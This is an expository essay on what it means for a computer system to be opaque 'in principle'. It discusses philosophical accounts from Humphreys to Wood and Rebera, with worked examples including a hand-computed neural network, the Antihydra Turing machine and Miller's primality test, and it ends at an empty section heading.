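# Three sources of in-principle opacity: unknown laws, uninterpretable layers and self-rewriting software

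## The three reasons and where the list comes from

A computer system is opaque when something prevents people from knowing or understanding how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Often the obstacle is ordinary. For example, a customer who is refused a loan cannot look inside the bank's scoring software, though the bank's own programmers can. Some philosophers think there is also a harder kind of opacity, which affects a system's developers as much as its users. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, July 2026) calls such systems opaque "in principle", meaning that no human, user or developer, may be in a position to understand them.

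They give three reasons why a system can be opaque in principle. People may not (yet) know the mathematics or natural laws that govern it. The system may have many interconnected layers whose meaning or connection to the task humans cannot fully identify. Or it may have authority to rewrite its own program while running, so nobody can be certain afterwards what code it ran.

Wood and Rebera give no examples of the three reasons, so the ones here are this report's own. An example of unknown mathematics is a program that tests one number after another and stops only if it finds a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. Nobody can say whether it will ever stop, even though its code is readable. An example of uninterpretable layers is an image classifier that turns a photograph of a dog into several thousand intermediate numbers, none of which anyone can match to an ear, a tail or any other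 nameable feature. An example of self-rewriting software is a drone that revises its own target-recognition code in flight and lands with a different program from the one its crew loaded.

The missing knowledge differs from case to case. The programmer with the conjecture knows which code is running and understands every line, and lacks only a fact about numbers. The drone's engineers might understand every version of its software but not know which version was running when it fired.

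The list takes up one sentence of the paper, and Wood and Rebera do not argue for it at length. They ask how people, especially soldiers, can responsibly use systems they do not understand, and it hardly matters for that question whether the ignorance is permanent or temporary. Wood had already criticised the usual technical remedy, software that generates explanations of its outputs, in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024).

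Wood and Rebera make a much more ambitious claim about machine learning, the practice of setting a program's behaviour by fitting it to data instead of writing out rules. They hold that virtually all such systems, when trained on large datasets, are opaque both in practice and in principle. They argue that the systems are opaque in practice because the training data, the weights and the connections between them are too many for anyone to go through, and because developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before a full review could finish. They argue that the systems are also opaque in principle because they have set part of their own programs, possibly without human oversight. There may be no human who knows which elements of the result come directly from human input, which follow logically from that input, and which are statistical patterns picked up from the data. Wood and Rebera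 exempt symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and some small trained models.

### Burrell's three forms

They name Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* as the precursor, and take from it the point that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, which Paul Humphreys's earlier definitions also build in. Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps an algorithm to itself, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people lack the specialist skill of reading code. The third comes from the way learning algorithms work at scale. Even an expert with full access faces a procedure that adjusts a huge number of quantities together, in steps that do not match those of human reasoning.

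*Targeting in the Black Box*, a Lieber Institute post, discusses military targeting software using three matching reasons for opacity, which it calls intentional concealment, technological illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. It predicts that all three will probably affect such software.

Of Burrell's three forms of opacity, disclosure can remove secrecy and education can remove illiteracy. That leaves the workings of learning algorithms as the only candidate for opacity in principle. Wood and Rebera in effect split this third form in two, treating the number of parts as opacity in practice and the layers' lack of meaning as opacity in principle. They also add unknown laws and self-rewriting software, which are not among Burrell's forms.

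Other writers list different sources of opacity. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) count eight, including complexity, representations foreign to humans, missing tools, and knowledge lost with the programmers who held it. Self-rewriting software is not on their list. They suggest ways of dealing with each source, but concede that some representations may be untranslatable and that some problems may need more computing power than anyone can supply.

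Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, uses "deep opacity" for opacity that even experts making their best efforts cannot remove. Müller puts the standard black box of machine learning in a separate, milder category, because an expert analyst can overcome its opacity even though it is opaque to both user and programmer. The example of deep opacity is the question of whether a supposedly anonymous dataset could ever reveal who is in it. Nobody can answer this, because nobody knows what future methods, or other datasets combined with this one, might reveal. So two philosophical accounts written within about a year of each other both recognise an irremovable kind of opacity but disagree about whether ordinary neural networks have it.

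### A network small enough to compute by hand

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In conventional software, people write all of it. In a neural network, people write a fairly short piece of code that fixes the order in which the computer multiplies and adds. The code is combined with a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine the output. When Wood and Rebera say that a system has set part of its own program, they mean the weights.

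The calculation runs in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another. To produce one entry of the new list, a layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called a bias, and usually applies a simple function to the total, z. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each entry is called a unit, and the layers before the final one are called hidden layers.

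Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook, work through a small example with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The output should be 1 exactly when one of the inputs is 1. No single weighted sum can do this, because as x2 goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise when x1 is 0 and fall when x1 is 1, and a fixed weight on x2 cannot do both. The linear formula with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, credit Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with proving in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute some functions as simple as this one.

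One hidden layer with two units, h1 and h2, solves the problem:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Unit h1 counts how many inputs are on. Unit h2 stays at 0 unless both are on, in which case the output formula uses it to cancel the count. The network consists of nine numbers, including biases, and nothing about it is opaque.

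The table is also a complete verification of the network. Verifying a program means showing, by proof or by checking, that it has a stated property. Here the property is that y equals 1 if and only if exactly one input is 1, and the table covers all four possible input combinations. Someone could do the arithmetic for each without noticing that h1 is a counter, so it is possible to verify a program without understanding it.

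### Weights that nobody chose

Goodfellow and colleagues picked those weights by hand, but weights ordinarily come from training. The computer starts with small random weights, runs the network on examples, and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, shifts the weight slightly that way, and repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times. The examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what the hidden layers should do, and many different sets of weights may work equally well. Even for the two-input task, Goodfellow and colleagues point out, training would usually not arrive at whole numbers.

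Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Feedforward Neural Networks*, show what it arrives at instead. Their task has three inputs: if x is 1 the output should equal y, and otherwise it should equal z. They first solve it by hand with two hidden units, one of which switches on when x and y are both 1, and the other when x is 0 and z is 1. Then they train a network of the same shape, passing over the eight possible inputs 10,000 times, and get this:

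- h1 = max(0, 2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
- h2 = max(0, 3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
- output = S(−4.42·h1 + 6.64·h2 + 4.95)

Here S is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, with large positive numbers near 1 and large negative ones near 0. The trained network is right to within 1% on every input. Poole and Mackworth remark that it is difficult to explain why even this simple network works, and that realistic networks have too many parameters for anyone to try.

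This seems a little pessimistic about the small network, since the paper's own rough reading of the hidden units explains most of how it works. The output formula starts from 4.95, which amounts to a yes. h1 is clearly positive except when x is 0 and z is 1, and its negative weight turns the yes into a no. h2 is large only when x and y are both 1, and it turns the no back into a yes. A person can follow this method, even though a programmer wouldn't choose it.

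Poole and Mackworth also train a network to recognise handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. It has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 units and 10 outputs, with 407,050 weights and biases in total, and it correctly identifies the digit in 97% of test images. Although this network is tiny by current standards, nobody could verify it with a table like the one for the two-input network, because 256 possible brightness levels per pixel allow about 10^1888 possible images. Verifying it would require a proof that covered all of them at once, and that proof would first need an exact definition of a correctly recognised digit.

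When training ends, the operator can fix the network's weights before putting it into use. A system whose program and weights do not change after release is a frozen system. Müller describes learning systems as typically still evolving, with their internal patterns shifting as new data or feedback comes in. That is true where the operator lets training continue during use, but not of a frozen network, however large.

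Wood and Rebera write that the types of AI now spreading through society are opaque in practice and in principle "for all of the above reasons", and they extend this to any system based on neural networks. Read literally, this is too strong. A frozen network does not rewrite its program during operation, so the self-rewriting reason cannot apply to it. Anyone can understand the two-input network in a few minutes, though Wood and Rebera's exemption for small models presumably covers it. They cite Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) in support, but Søgaard treats the matter as less settled, asking which of five common properties of deep networks are sufficient for which of two kinds of opacity.

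The argument from self-set programs has another gap. No person chose the weights 2.47 and 0.228 or oversaw the choice, but it doesn't follow that no one can find out what they do. Poole and Mackworth's three-input network set its own weights in this sense, and a person can read it with some effort. The process that produced the weights isn't mysterious either. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which is transparent enough that beginners often program it as an exercise, from the trained network, where people locate the opacity.

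Every number in a trained network can be inspected. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that such networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, but argues that, in general, nobody can interpret the formula in terms of what it is about, such as a digit, a tumour or a tank. Developers do not start out with such an interpretation because training set the weights. Whether they could ever obtain one depends on the layers.

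## What "in principle" can mean

Writers on opacity use "in principle" to mean several different things, so we need to settle its meaning before asking whether anyone could ever interpret a network's layers. Even the contrast with "in practice" is unclear. Wood and Rebera describe the in-practice opacity of large trained models as "potentially insurmountable", yet many readers would call a barrier that nobody can ever overcome an "in principle" one.

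### Humphreys's two definitions

Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations, which are programs that calculate step by step how a modelled system such as the climate changes over time. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines two kinds of opacity. Both definitions refer to a process, an agent X, and the "epistemically relevant" elements of the process. Which elements are relevant depends on the process. In a mathematical proof, they would be the steps X needs to see that the theorem is true.

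- A process is epistemically opaque to X at time t if and only if there is at least one relevant element that X does not know at t.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements.

Ordinary epistemic opacity can be temporary, as when a student who can't follow a proof on Monday follows it on Friday. Essential opacity is permanent because it depends on what kind of being X is. Each element may still be knowable on its own. For example, a person could check any single addition in a weather simulation but could never check all of them.

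Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand "in practice". A processor that performs a billion operations a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour. A person checking one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 114,000 years to check them all.

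This looks like a weak basis for a claim about impossibility, and Humphreys himself insists on the difference between "in practice" and "in principle". In a later section titled "In practice, not in principle", he criticises philosophers who say that a person could in principle work out any simulation without a computer, and he calls a similar appeal to infinitely fast machines a "philosophical fantasy". Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) quotes a later version of the passage, in which Humphreys compares these limits to those of eyesight. He says that humans cannot in principle see atoms, and that they likewise cannot in principle have unlimited memory or speed.

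So the argument is consistent if X's "nature" includes a finite brain and a finite life, and the 114,000 years are then the right kind of evidence. But the conclusion is only that human beings as they are cannot follow every step. Wood and Rebera classify this obstacle as opacity in practice, because there are too many parts for anyone to go through. A large simulation is therefore essentially opaque in Humphreys's terms and opaque in practice in theirs, without any disagreement about the facts.

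Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss suggested that mathematicians might one day find direct formulas for models that now need simulation. Humphreys concedes in the article that the relation between the model and its application would then no longer be opaque. But human nature would not have changed, so it cannot fully explain the opacity, which must also depend on the state of mathematics at the time. Humphreys could reply that even then nobody could follow the old simulation's steps, and that the formula would only make it unnecessary to try. That reply saves the definition, but it also makes essential opacity matter less, since people would have the understanding they wanted.

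In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) describes Humphreys opacity as an inability to follow the steps from input to output "in a timely manner", and sets aside whether this is due to physical reality or a weighing of costs and benefits. Because this description includes a time limit, a process can count as opaque if the person in charge has an hour to follow the steps but would need a week.

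### Which impossibility?

Durán and Formanek ask what kind of impossibility Humphreys needs. Logical impossibility is too strong, because the idea of a person surveying a trillion steps contains no contradiction. Metaphysical impossibility would require an agreed account of human essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. Physical impossibility depends on which physical theory one adopts. They settle on the common-sense reading, which is the one that makes Humphreys's argument work. On this reading, something is impossible if people with finite time, space and mental capacity cannot do it.

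They also restate what the agent is supposed to know. In their version, the relevant elements are the steps of a justification, an argument that leads from the starting assumptions to the result. An agent may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them too quickly, or may have them all but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them in a finite time. Their definition joins these failures with "and", but their explanation implies that either one should be enough. Someone who knows a processor's circuits can justify every step of a short program that prints "hello world", so the program is not opaque to that person.

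Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that software becomes opaque because of bad habits, such as patching a program with workarounds that nobody fully understands, and not because of its size. Newman agrees that nobody can check every path through a large program, but thinks that nobody needs to if its designers have divided it into manageable components. Newman cites research on a large, long-lived system in which faults spanning several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as faults within one component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist into the next release.

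Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity too, since engineers deliberately hide lower-level details from programmers working at a higher level. This is true but a weak objection to Newman, because a programmer who needs the hidden details can usually look them up. A more serious limitation is that Newman's remedy relies on people having chosen the components and knowing what each is for. Training a neural network doesn't involve assigning jobs to components in this way, so if a trained network has components with distinct jobs, researchers have to discover them.

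### Knowing every step without understanding

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's definition depends on how one divides the process into elements. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated climate on each date, there are few enough for a scientist to know them. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every one is relevant.

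Beisbart also thinks that checking steps is the wrong goal. He imagines a "super-scientist" called Susan who knows every relevant calculation in a simulation and has checked that each is correct. She knows that a variable v is greater than 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier v was greater than 0.8 and two other variables were each greater than 0.1. She may still not grasp that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if they had been different. In that case she doesn't understand the simulation, even though nothing in it is opaque to her by the surveying standard.

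Beisbart therefore defines opacity by how hard it is for average scientists to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise, once they have built the method and first applied it. One example is HadCM3, a British climate model that gave a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. Knowing why it gave this figure is fairly easy in one sense, because the modellers know the starting conditions, the equations, and that the program solves those equations well enough. Understanding why is much harder, because it includes being able to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

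This seems closer than step-counting to what people want when they complain about black boxes. It is less helpful with "in principle", because we can't tell from how difficult something is whether further work could make it easier. Beisbart considers defining opacity as the impossibility of access, but rejects this because nobody could then overcome opacity. That is reasonable for the everyday word, but anyone who calls a system opaque in principle is claiming that nobody can overcome its opacity, and needs to say why.

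### A pendulum that stops being opaque

San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024) also treats opacity as a matter of degree, but keeps Humphreys's definitions. An agent's knowledge can improve over time, so ordinary opacity can fall, but not below the level that essential opacity sets for that kind of agent.

San Pedro tests this floor on a simple pendulum. If θ is the angle of the string, L its length, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ″ the rate at which the angular speed changes, then the pendulum obeys

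θ″ + (g/L)·sin θ = 0

San Pedro treats this equation as one that needs a computer to solve it in small steps. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the equation becomes θ″ + (g/L)·θ = 0. A student can solve that on paper. If the pendulum starts at rest at angle θ₀, the solution is

θ(t) = θ₀·cos(√(g/L)·t)

San Pedro calls the result fully transparent and concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque. One could object that the student has replaced the simulation with a different calculation. San Pedro replies that choosing and simplifying a model are part of simulation in the broad sense, but admits that expert knowledge might absorb the opacity instead of removing it.

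The objection has some force. With θ in radians, the approximation overstates sin θ by about 0.5% at 10 degrees but by 57% at 90 degrees, so the transparent formula solves an easier problem than the original. But mathematicians have had an exact solution for large swings since the nineteenth century, written with elliptic functions. A computer has to calculate the values of these functions, as it does for a cosine. This is the kind of advance that Frigg and Reiss had in mind, and it shows how a calculation can look irreducibly opaque to someone who lacks the right mathematics.

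### Opacity that does not come from human limits

All these accounts define opacity relative to a human being. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from an agent's limitations nor changes with them. If so, some systems would be just as opaque to a faster and cleverer reader, and a definition based on X's nature would not explain why.

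Besides deep opacity, Müller distinguishes two milder kinds. Under shallow opacity, the people affected by a system do not know how it reached its output, but the institution using it could find out. Under standard opacity, the analysts do not know either. Müller is not quite consistent about standard opacity, treating it at one point as a limit on what experts can know "even after research" and at another as something an expert analyst can overcome.

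Müller's argument for deep opacity, that nobody can know what future methods or added data will reveal, is plausible for most datasets, but one of Müller's own remedies shows that it isn't true of all of them. Suppose a survey includes an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each respondent secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer according to the second toss. If 40% of the answers are yes, the random half contributed about 25 percentage points and the truthful half about 15, so the true share is about 30%.

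The analyst gets the statistic, but no single answer reveals much. Someone whose true answer is yes will say yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no will say yes with probability 1/4. A recorded yes can therefore multiply the odds that the true answer is yes by at most three, whatever other data anyone holds. The proof covers every method, including those not yet invented. Müller accordingly says that avoiding deep opacity is "not impossible", though it would require massive changes, in particular the avoidance of identifiable data. Such changes would not protect the identifiable data that organisations have already released.

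### Four barriers and a test for each

These disagreements become easier to handle if one separates four barriers that people may have in mind when they say "in principle".

In the weakest sense, "in principle" refers to a barrier of present knowledge. Nobody understands the system now, but a discovery could change that. A barrier is of this kind if we can describe a theorem, law or technique that would let people understand the system as it stands and that nothing now known rules out. Wood and Rebera's first reason, that the governing mathematics or natural laws "may not (yet) be known", fits only this reading. Even without the "yet", it describes what is known at a particular time, as Humphreys's definition does. Their phrase about layers that are not "fully identifiable for humans" suggests a limit of the human mind instead, and their worry about which code was running suggests lost evidence.

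A barrier of human capacity exists when the facts are available but no human mind can take them in. This requires that a reader with unlimited memory and speed, but no new facts, would understand the system, and that no summary short enough for a person would do the same job. People often overlook the second condition. Nobody can add up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion one at a time, but anyone can multiply a trillion by a trillion and one, halve the result, and get 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000. A huge number of steps therefore does not prove a barrier of capacity. Anyone who claims one has to explain why no good summary exists, because otherwise they have shown only that nobody has found one.

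A provable barrier rests on a theorem that no general method, or no proof from given axioms, can settle a certain question. Testing for one means naming the theorem, stating exactly which question it shows can't be settled in this way, and checking that the system meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem may be narrower than it sounds, because a question that no single method can answer for every possible program may still be answerable for a particular one.

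When the barrier is missing records, the facts once existed but nobody kept them. The test is whether two different histories could have left exactly the same evidence. Suppose a program adds two positive whole numbers, stores the total of 10 and erases everything else. The numbers may have been 3 and 7, or 4 and 6, and no amount of intelligence will recover which. This barrier is permanent once it exists, but it's often easy to prevent. In this case, the programmer could have stored both numbers.

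Provable barriers and missing records both fit Alvarado's description, because a more capable mind would still face them. Durán and Formanek read Humphreys's essential opacity as a barrier that comes from the limits of human capacity.

### Secrecy, cost, chaos and irreducibility

Secrecy is the simplest of several other obstacles that can make a system look opaque in principle when it isn't. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a tool that the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long patients would need to recover. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about how the tool worked, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. If a court order would be enough to remove a system's opacity, the system was never opaque in principle, because a court order can't change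 mathematical limits or the limits of human memory.

Long computing times can also keep people ignorant for a long time. Climate scientists can learn how a change in the treatment of clouds would affect the predicted sea level by running the model again. Beisbart cites a figure of about four hours of computing time per simulated month for a low-resolution version of HadCM3 on one processor. At that rate, simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. Beisbart counts such long computing times as a source of opacity, which makes sense if opacity is defined by difficulty, but a bigger computing budget would remove this source.

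A person can understand a chaotic process completely and still be unable to predict it for long. Suppose a rule takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part, and repeats. A small error in the starting number doubles at each step, so an error of one in a million grows to more than a half after 19 steps, which makes the forecast worthless. Measuring the start ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four steps. But the rule is clear, and with an exact starting number the uncertainty vanishes. If the start is 1/7, the values run 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 and back to 1/7, so we can tell without calculating every step that the value after 1,000 steps is 2/7.

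A computationally irreducible process has no such shortcut. The term comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, and means that nobody can find the outcome with substantially less work than running the process itself. A likely example is Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Some patterns do allow shortcuts. A five-cell pattern called a glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps, so on an otherwise empty grid it moves 1,000 cells in 4,000 steps. For a large random pattern, nobody knows a general way to find the state after 4,000 steps without computing every step.

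Whether irreducibility amounts to opacity depends on what one wants to know. Anyone can explain why a particular cell is on by looking at nine cells one step earlier, and a person can check all of a short run on a small grid. Beisbart nevertheless calls Game of Life simulations opaque, because it is very hard to understand how their outcomes arise from such simple rules. Irreducibility alone seems to rule out only shortcuts to the outcome. When a run is also too long for anyone to follow, irreducibility can complete an argument for a barrier of human capacity, because it gives a reason to think that no short account would predict the result.

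### How many barriers can people remove?

Mann and colleagues' list of eight sources of opacity is a useful check because they wrote it to help engineers make systems more transparent. The last column of the table applies the four tests to any opacity that might remain after their remedies.

| Source of opacity | Remedies Mann and colleagues suggest | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simplify the model; explain only the parts that matter | Human capacity, if every accurate explanation is too long |
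| Representations foreign to humans | Match internal patterns to human concepts; introduce new concepts; approximate | Human capacity, if some patterns fit no concept that people could learn |
| Missing skills and knowledge | Education; explanations for different audiences; experts | Nothing, if experts have the knowledge |
| Missing tools | Develop the tools | Present knowledge, until someone does |
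| Lacking resources | More computing power, time or money; less demanding methods | Cost, which for some problems no budget could cover |
| Dependence on other people's expertise | Collaboration; trustworthy institutions | Nothing, for the group as a whole |
| Lost knowledge | Reverse engineering; documentation; replacement | Missing records, if too little survives |
| Intentional concealment | Disclosure laws; open-source software; reverse engineering; whistle-blowing | Nothing, after full disclosure |

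People can thus remove three of the eight completely, at least as a group, and a fourth once they have invented the right tools. They can also remove the other four in many cases, and anyone who says a particular case is an exception has to show that it is.

But some of the remedies do not make the original system understandable. A company that replaces an old program with a modern one, or a large model with a simple one, removes the opaque system without understanding it, much as the small-swing formula left large swings unexplained. That may be all an engineer needs, but it does not show that anyone could have understood the original.

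Reverse engineering can provide such evidence if enough has survived. Mann and colleagues' example of lost knowledge is COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s. Many businesses still use it, although the last generation of its programmers is retiring. Their successors can relearn the language and work out what an old program does because the businesses still have the code. They could not do this for a program that had overwritten itself and left no copy.

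## Programs whose behaviour depends on unproved mathematics

Wood and Rebera think a system can be opaque in principle because nobody knows the mathematics or natural laws behind it. The mathematical case is easier to examine, because there can be questions nobody can answer even about a program short enough to print in full.

### Antihydra

A Turing machine is a simplified mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At any moment it is in one of a fixed number of states, and its program lists what to do for each combination of state and symbol. Here is the whole program of a six-state machine called Antihydra, spelled out from the shorthand in BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*:

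| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 0, move left, go to C | write 1, move left, go to E |
| C | write 1, move left, go to D | write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 0, move left, go to B |
| E | write 1, move left, go to F | write 1, move right, stay in E |
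| F | halt | write 0, move right, go to A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros.

In June 2024 mxdys, a contributor to the online research group bbchallenge, reported that the machine behaved almost randomly. Soon afterwards another contributor, Racheline, worked out that it was doing simple arithmetic, which the group's website gives as a short program. The program starts with a = 8 and b = 0. At each step it replaces a by 3a/2, rounded down, and adds 2 to b if the old a was even or subtracts 1 if it was odd. It halts if b reaches −1, which happens when there have been more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

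| Step | Old a | Odd or even | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 27 | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 60 | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 90 | 9 |
| 7 | 90 | even | 135 | 11 |
| 8 | 135 | odd | 202 | 10 |
| 9 | 202 | even | 303 | 12 |
| 10 | 303 | odd | 454 | 11 |

The translation is exact. The Turing machine takes 11 moves to set up the starting values on its tape and another 47 for the first row of this table.

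It almost certainly never halts. Suppose that each new value of a were odd or even with equal chance, like a coin toss. Then b would rise by 2 or fall by 1 with equal chance, and would gain a half per step on average. The chance P(b) of ever falling to −1 from a given b would satisfy

P(b) = ½·P(b + 2) + ½·P(b − 1)

and the solution is P(b) = r^(b+1), where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At the start, with b at 0, this gives a 62% chance of halting. After the ten steps in the table, the chance is already down to 0.3%. Researchers have simulated 2^38 steps, about 275 billion, by which point a has some 48 billion digits and b is above 137 billion. The estimated chance of halting is now less than one in 10^28,000,000,000.

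This is not a proof, because nothing in Antihydra is random. The values of a follow from the number 8, and they could in theory be odd for a very long stretch. Measuring in Reflection's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* describes such cases with the mathematician John Conway's word "probviously", for things that are probably obvious but that nobody can prove. It also points out that if a machine halts, anyone can prove it by running the machine for long enough, but proving that a machine never halts takes an argument that covers infinitely many steps.

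Since a grows by a factor of about 3/2 at each step, it stays close to K·(3/2)^n for some constant K. The nth value is odd if the fractional part of ½K·(3/2)^n (the part after the decimal point) is below a half, and even otherwise. The main difficulty is that very little is certain about how such fractional parts are distributed. Mahler (1968), in *An unsolved problem on the powers of 3/2*, asked whether there is any positive number ξ for which the fractional part of ξ·(3/2)^n stays below a half for every n. Such a pattern would be extremely lopsided, but *Up or down at every integer* (2026) describes the question as still open. A proof that the fractional parts for Antihydra's own constant are evenly distributed would show that odd and even values balance in the long run. That would rule out halting from some point on, although someone would still have to show that the simulations have already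 passed that point.

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still described Antihydra as unsolved in November 2026, but that could change quickly. *Measuring in Reflection* counted 1,618 six-state machines for which nobody knew whether they halt. By 30 October 2026 the wiki's count had fallen to 1,303, with AI systems contributing much of the recent work.

Anyone who can halve a number can follow Antihydra and explain any value of a from the one before. The unknown fact concerns the whole infinite run. When the missing knowledge is mathematical, people usually seem to understand a program's workings but not all of its properties. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to study six-state machines that nobody had analysed. For eleven of them, the agents found exact arithmetic rules like Antihydra's and proved them correct. Researchers now know what these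 eleven machines compute, but still don't know whether any of them halts.

Such a program is also easy to write on purpose. In 1876 Henri Brocard asked when n! + 1 is a perfect square, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The known cases are n = 4, 5 and 7 (4! + 1 = 25, 5! + 1 = 121 and 7! + 1 = 5,041), and nobody has found another or proved that there isn't one. *Measuring Decidability as Related to Busy Beaver Numbers* (2026) describes a 43-state Turing machine that searches for another case and halts if it finds one. Its designers chose the purpose of every state, but they don't know whether the machine will halt.

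### A test that lacked a guarantee for fifty years

Antihydra has no practical use, but some useful programs have also depended on unproved mathematics. One is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. Encryption software needs large primes, and checking a number with hundreds of digits by trying every possible divisor would take far too long.

To test an odd number n, Miller's method halves n − 1 repeatedly until the result, d, is odd. It then picks a positive number x smaller than n, called the base, divides x^d by n and keeps the remainder. It repeatedly squares the remainder, dividing by n each time and keeping the new remainder. If n is prime, Fermat's little theorem guarantees that x^(n−1) leaves the remainder 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. So for a prime, the sequence of remainders must either begin with 1 or contain n − 1 just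 before it reaches 1. Any other pattern proves that n is not prime.

Take n = 561 and base 2. Halving 560 four times gives 35, so the sequence starts with 2^35:

- 2^35 leaves 263
- 263² leaves 166
- 166² leaves 67
- 67² leaves 1

The number before the 1 is 67, which is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is not prime. Fermat's theorem alone would not have shown this, because 2^560 leaves a remainder of 1. The failed step also gives factors of 561. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and neither 66 nor 68 is, each must share a factor with 561. 66 shares the factor 33 and 68 shares the factor 17, and 33 × 17 = 561.

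A single base is not always enough. The number 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes with base 2 because 2^11, or 2,048, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2,047, and so 2^1023 does too. It fails with base 3. Valiant (2019) describes two ways to deal with this. Michael Rabin's version picks bases at random and accepts a small chance of error. A composite number passes with at most a quarter of bases, so the chance that it passes with 20 random bases is less than one in a trillion. Miller's version avoids randomness by trying every base up to a limit, but the proofs that any such limit is high enough assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Under that assumption, Eric Bach later showed that 2·(ln n)² is high enough, which means about 954,000 bases for a 300-digit number.

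The ordinary Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, where s is a complex number. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the general version, which is the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Each term in these functions is weighted according to the remainder when its number is divided by a fixed number. With division by 4, for example, the sum can become 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. If the general claim is true, primes are spread very evenly among the possible remainders. A composite number could pass Miller's test for every small base only if the small primes were spread so unevenly that the generalized hypothesis would be false.

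For half a century, programmers could read every line of Miller's test and explain why each step was there, but could not be sure that it would never call a composite number prime. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The test's guarantee no longer depends on an assumption. This is the clearest kind of barrier of present knowledge, because a discovery removed it without any change to the program.

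This dependence had also mattered less than one might expect. Computational Complexity (2004) notes that a fast primality test that needs no unproved assumption has existed since 2002, and most software used Rabin's test anyway, accepting its tiny chance of error. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) says the new proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography. Engineers who can't prove that a program works can often write a different one, or measure how unlikely it is to fail.

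### Seventeen million lines

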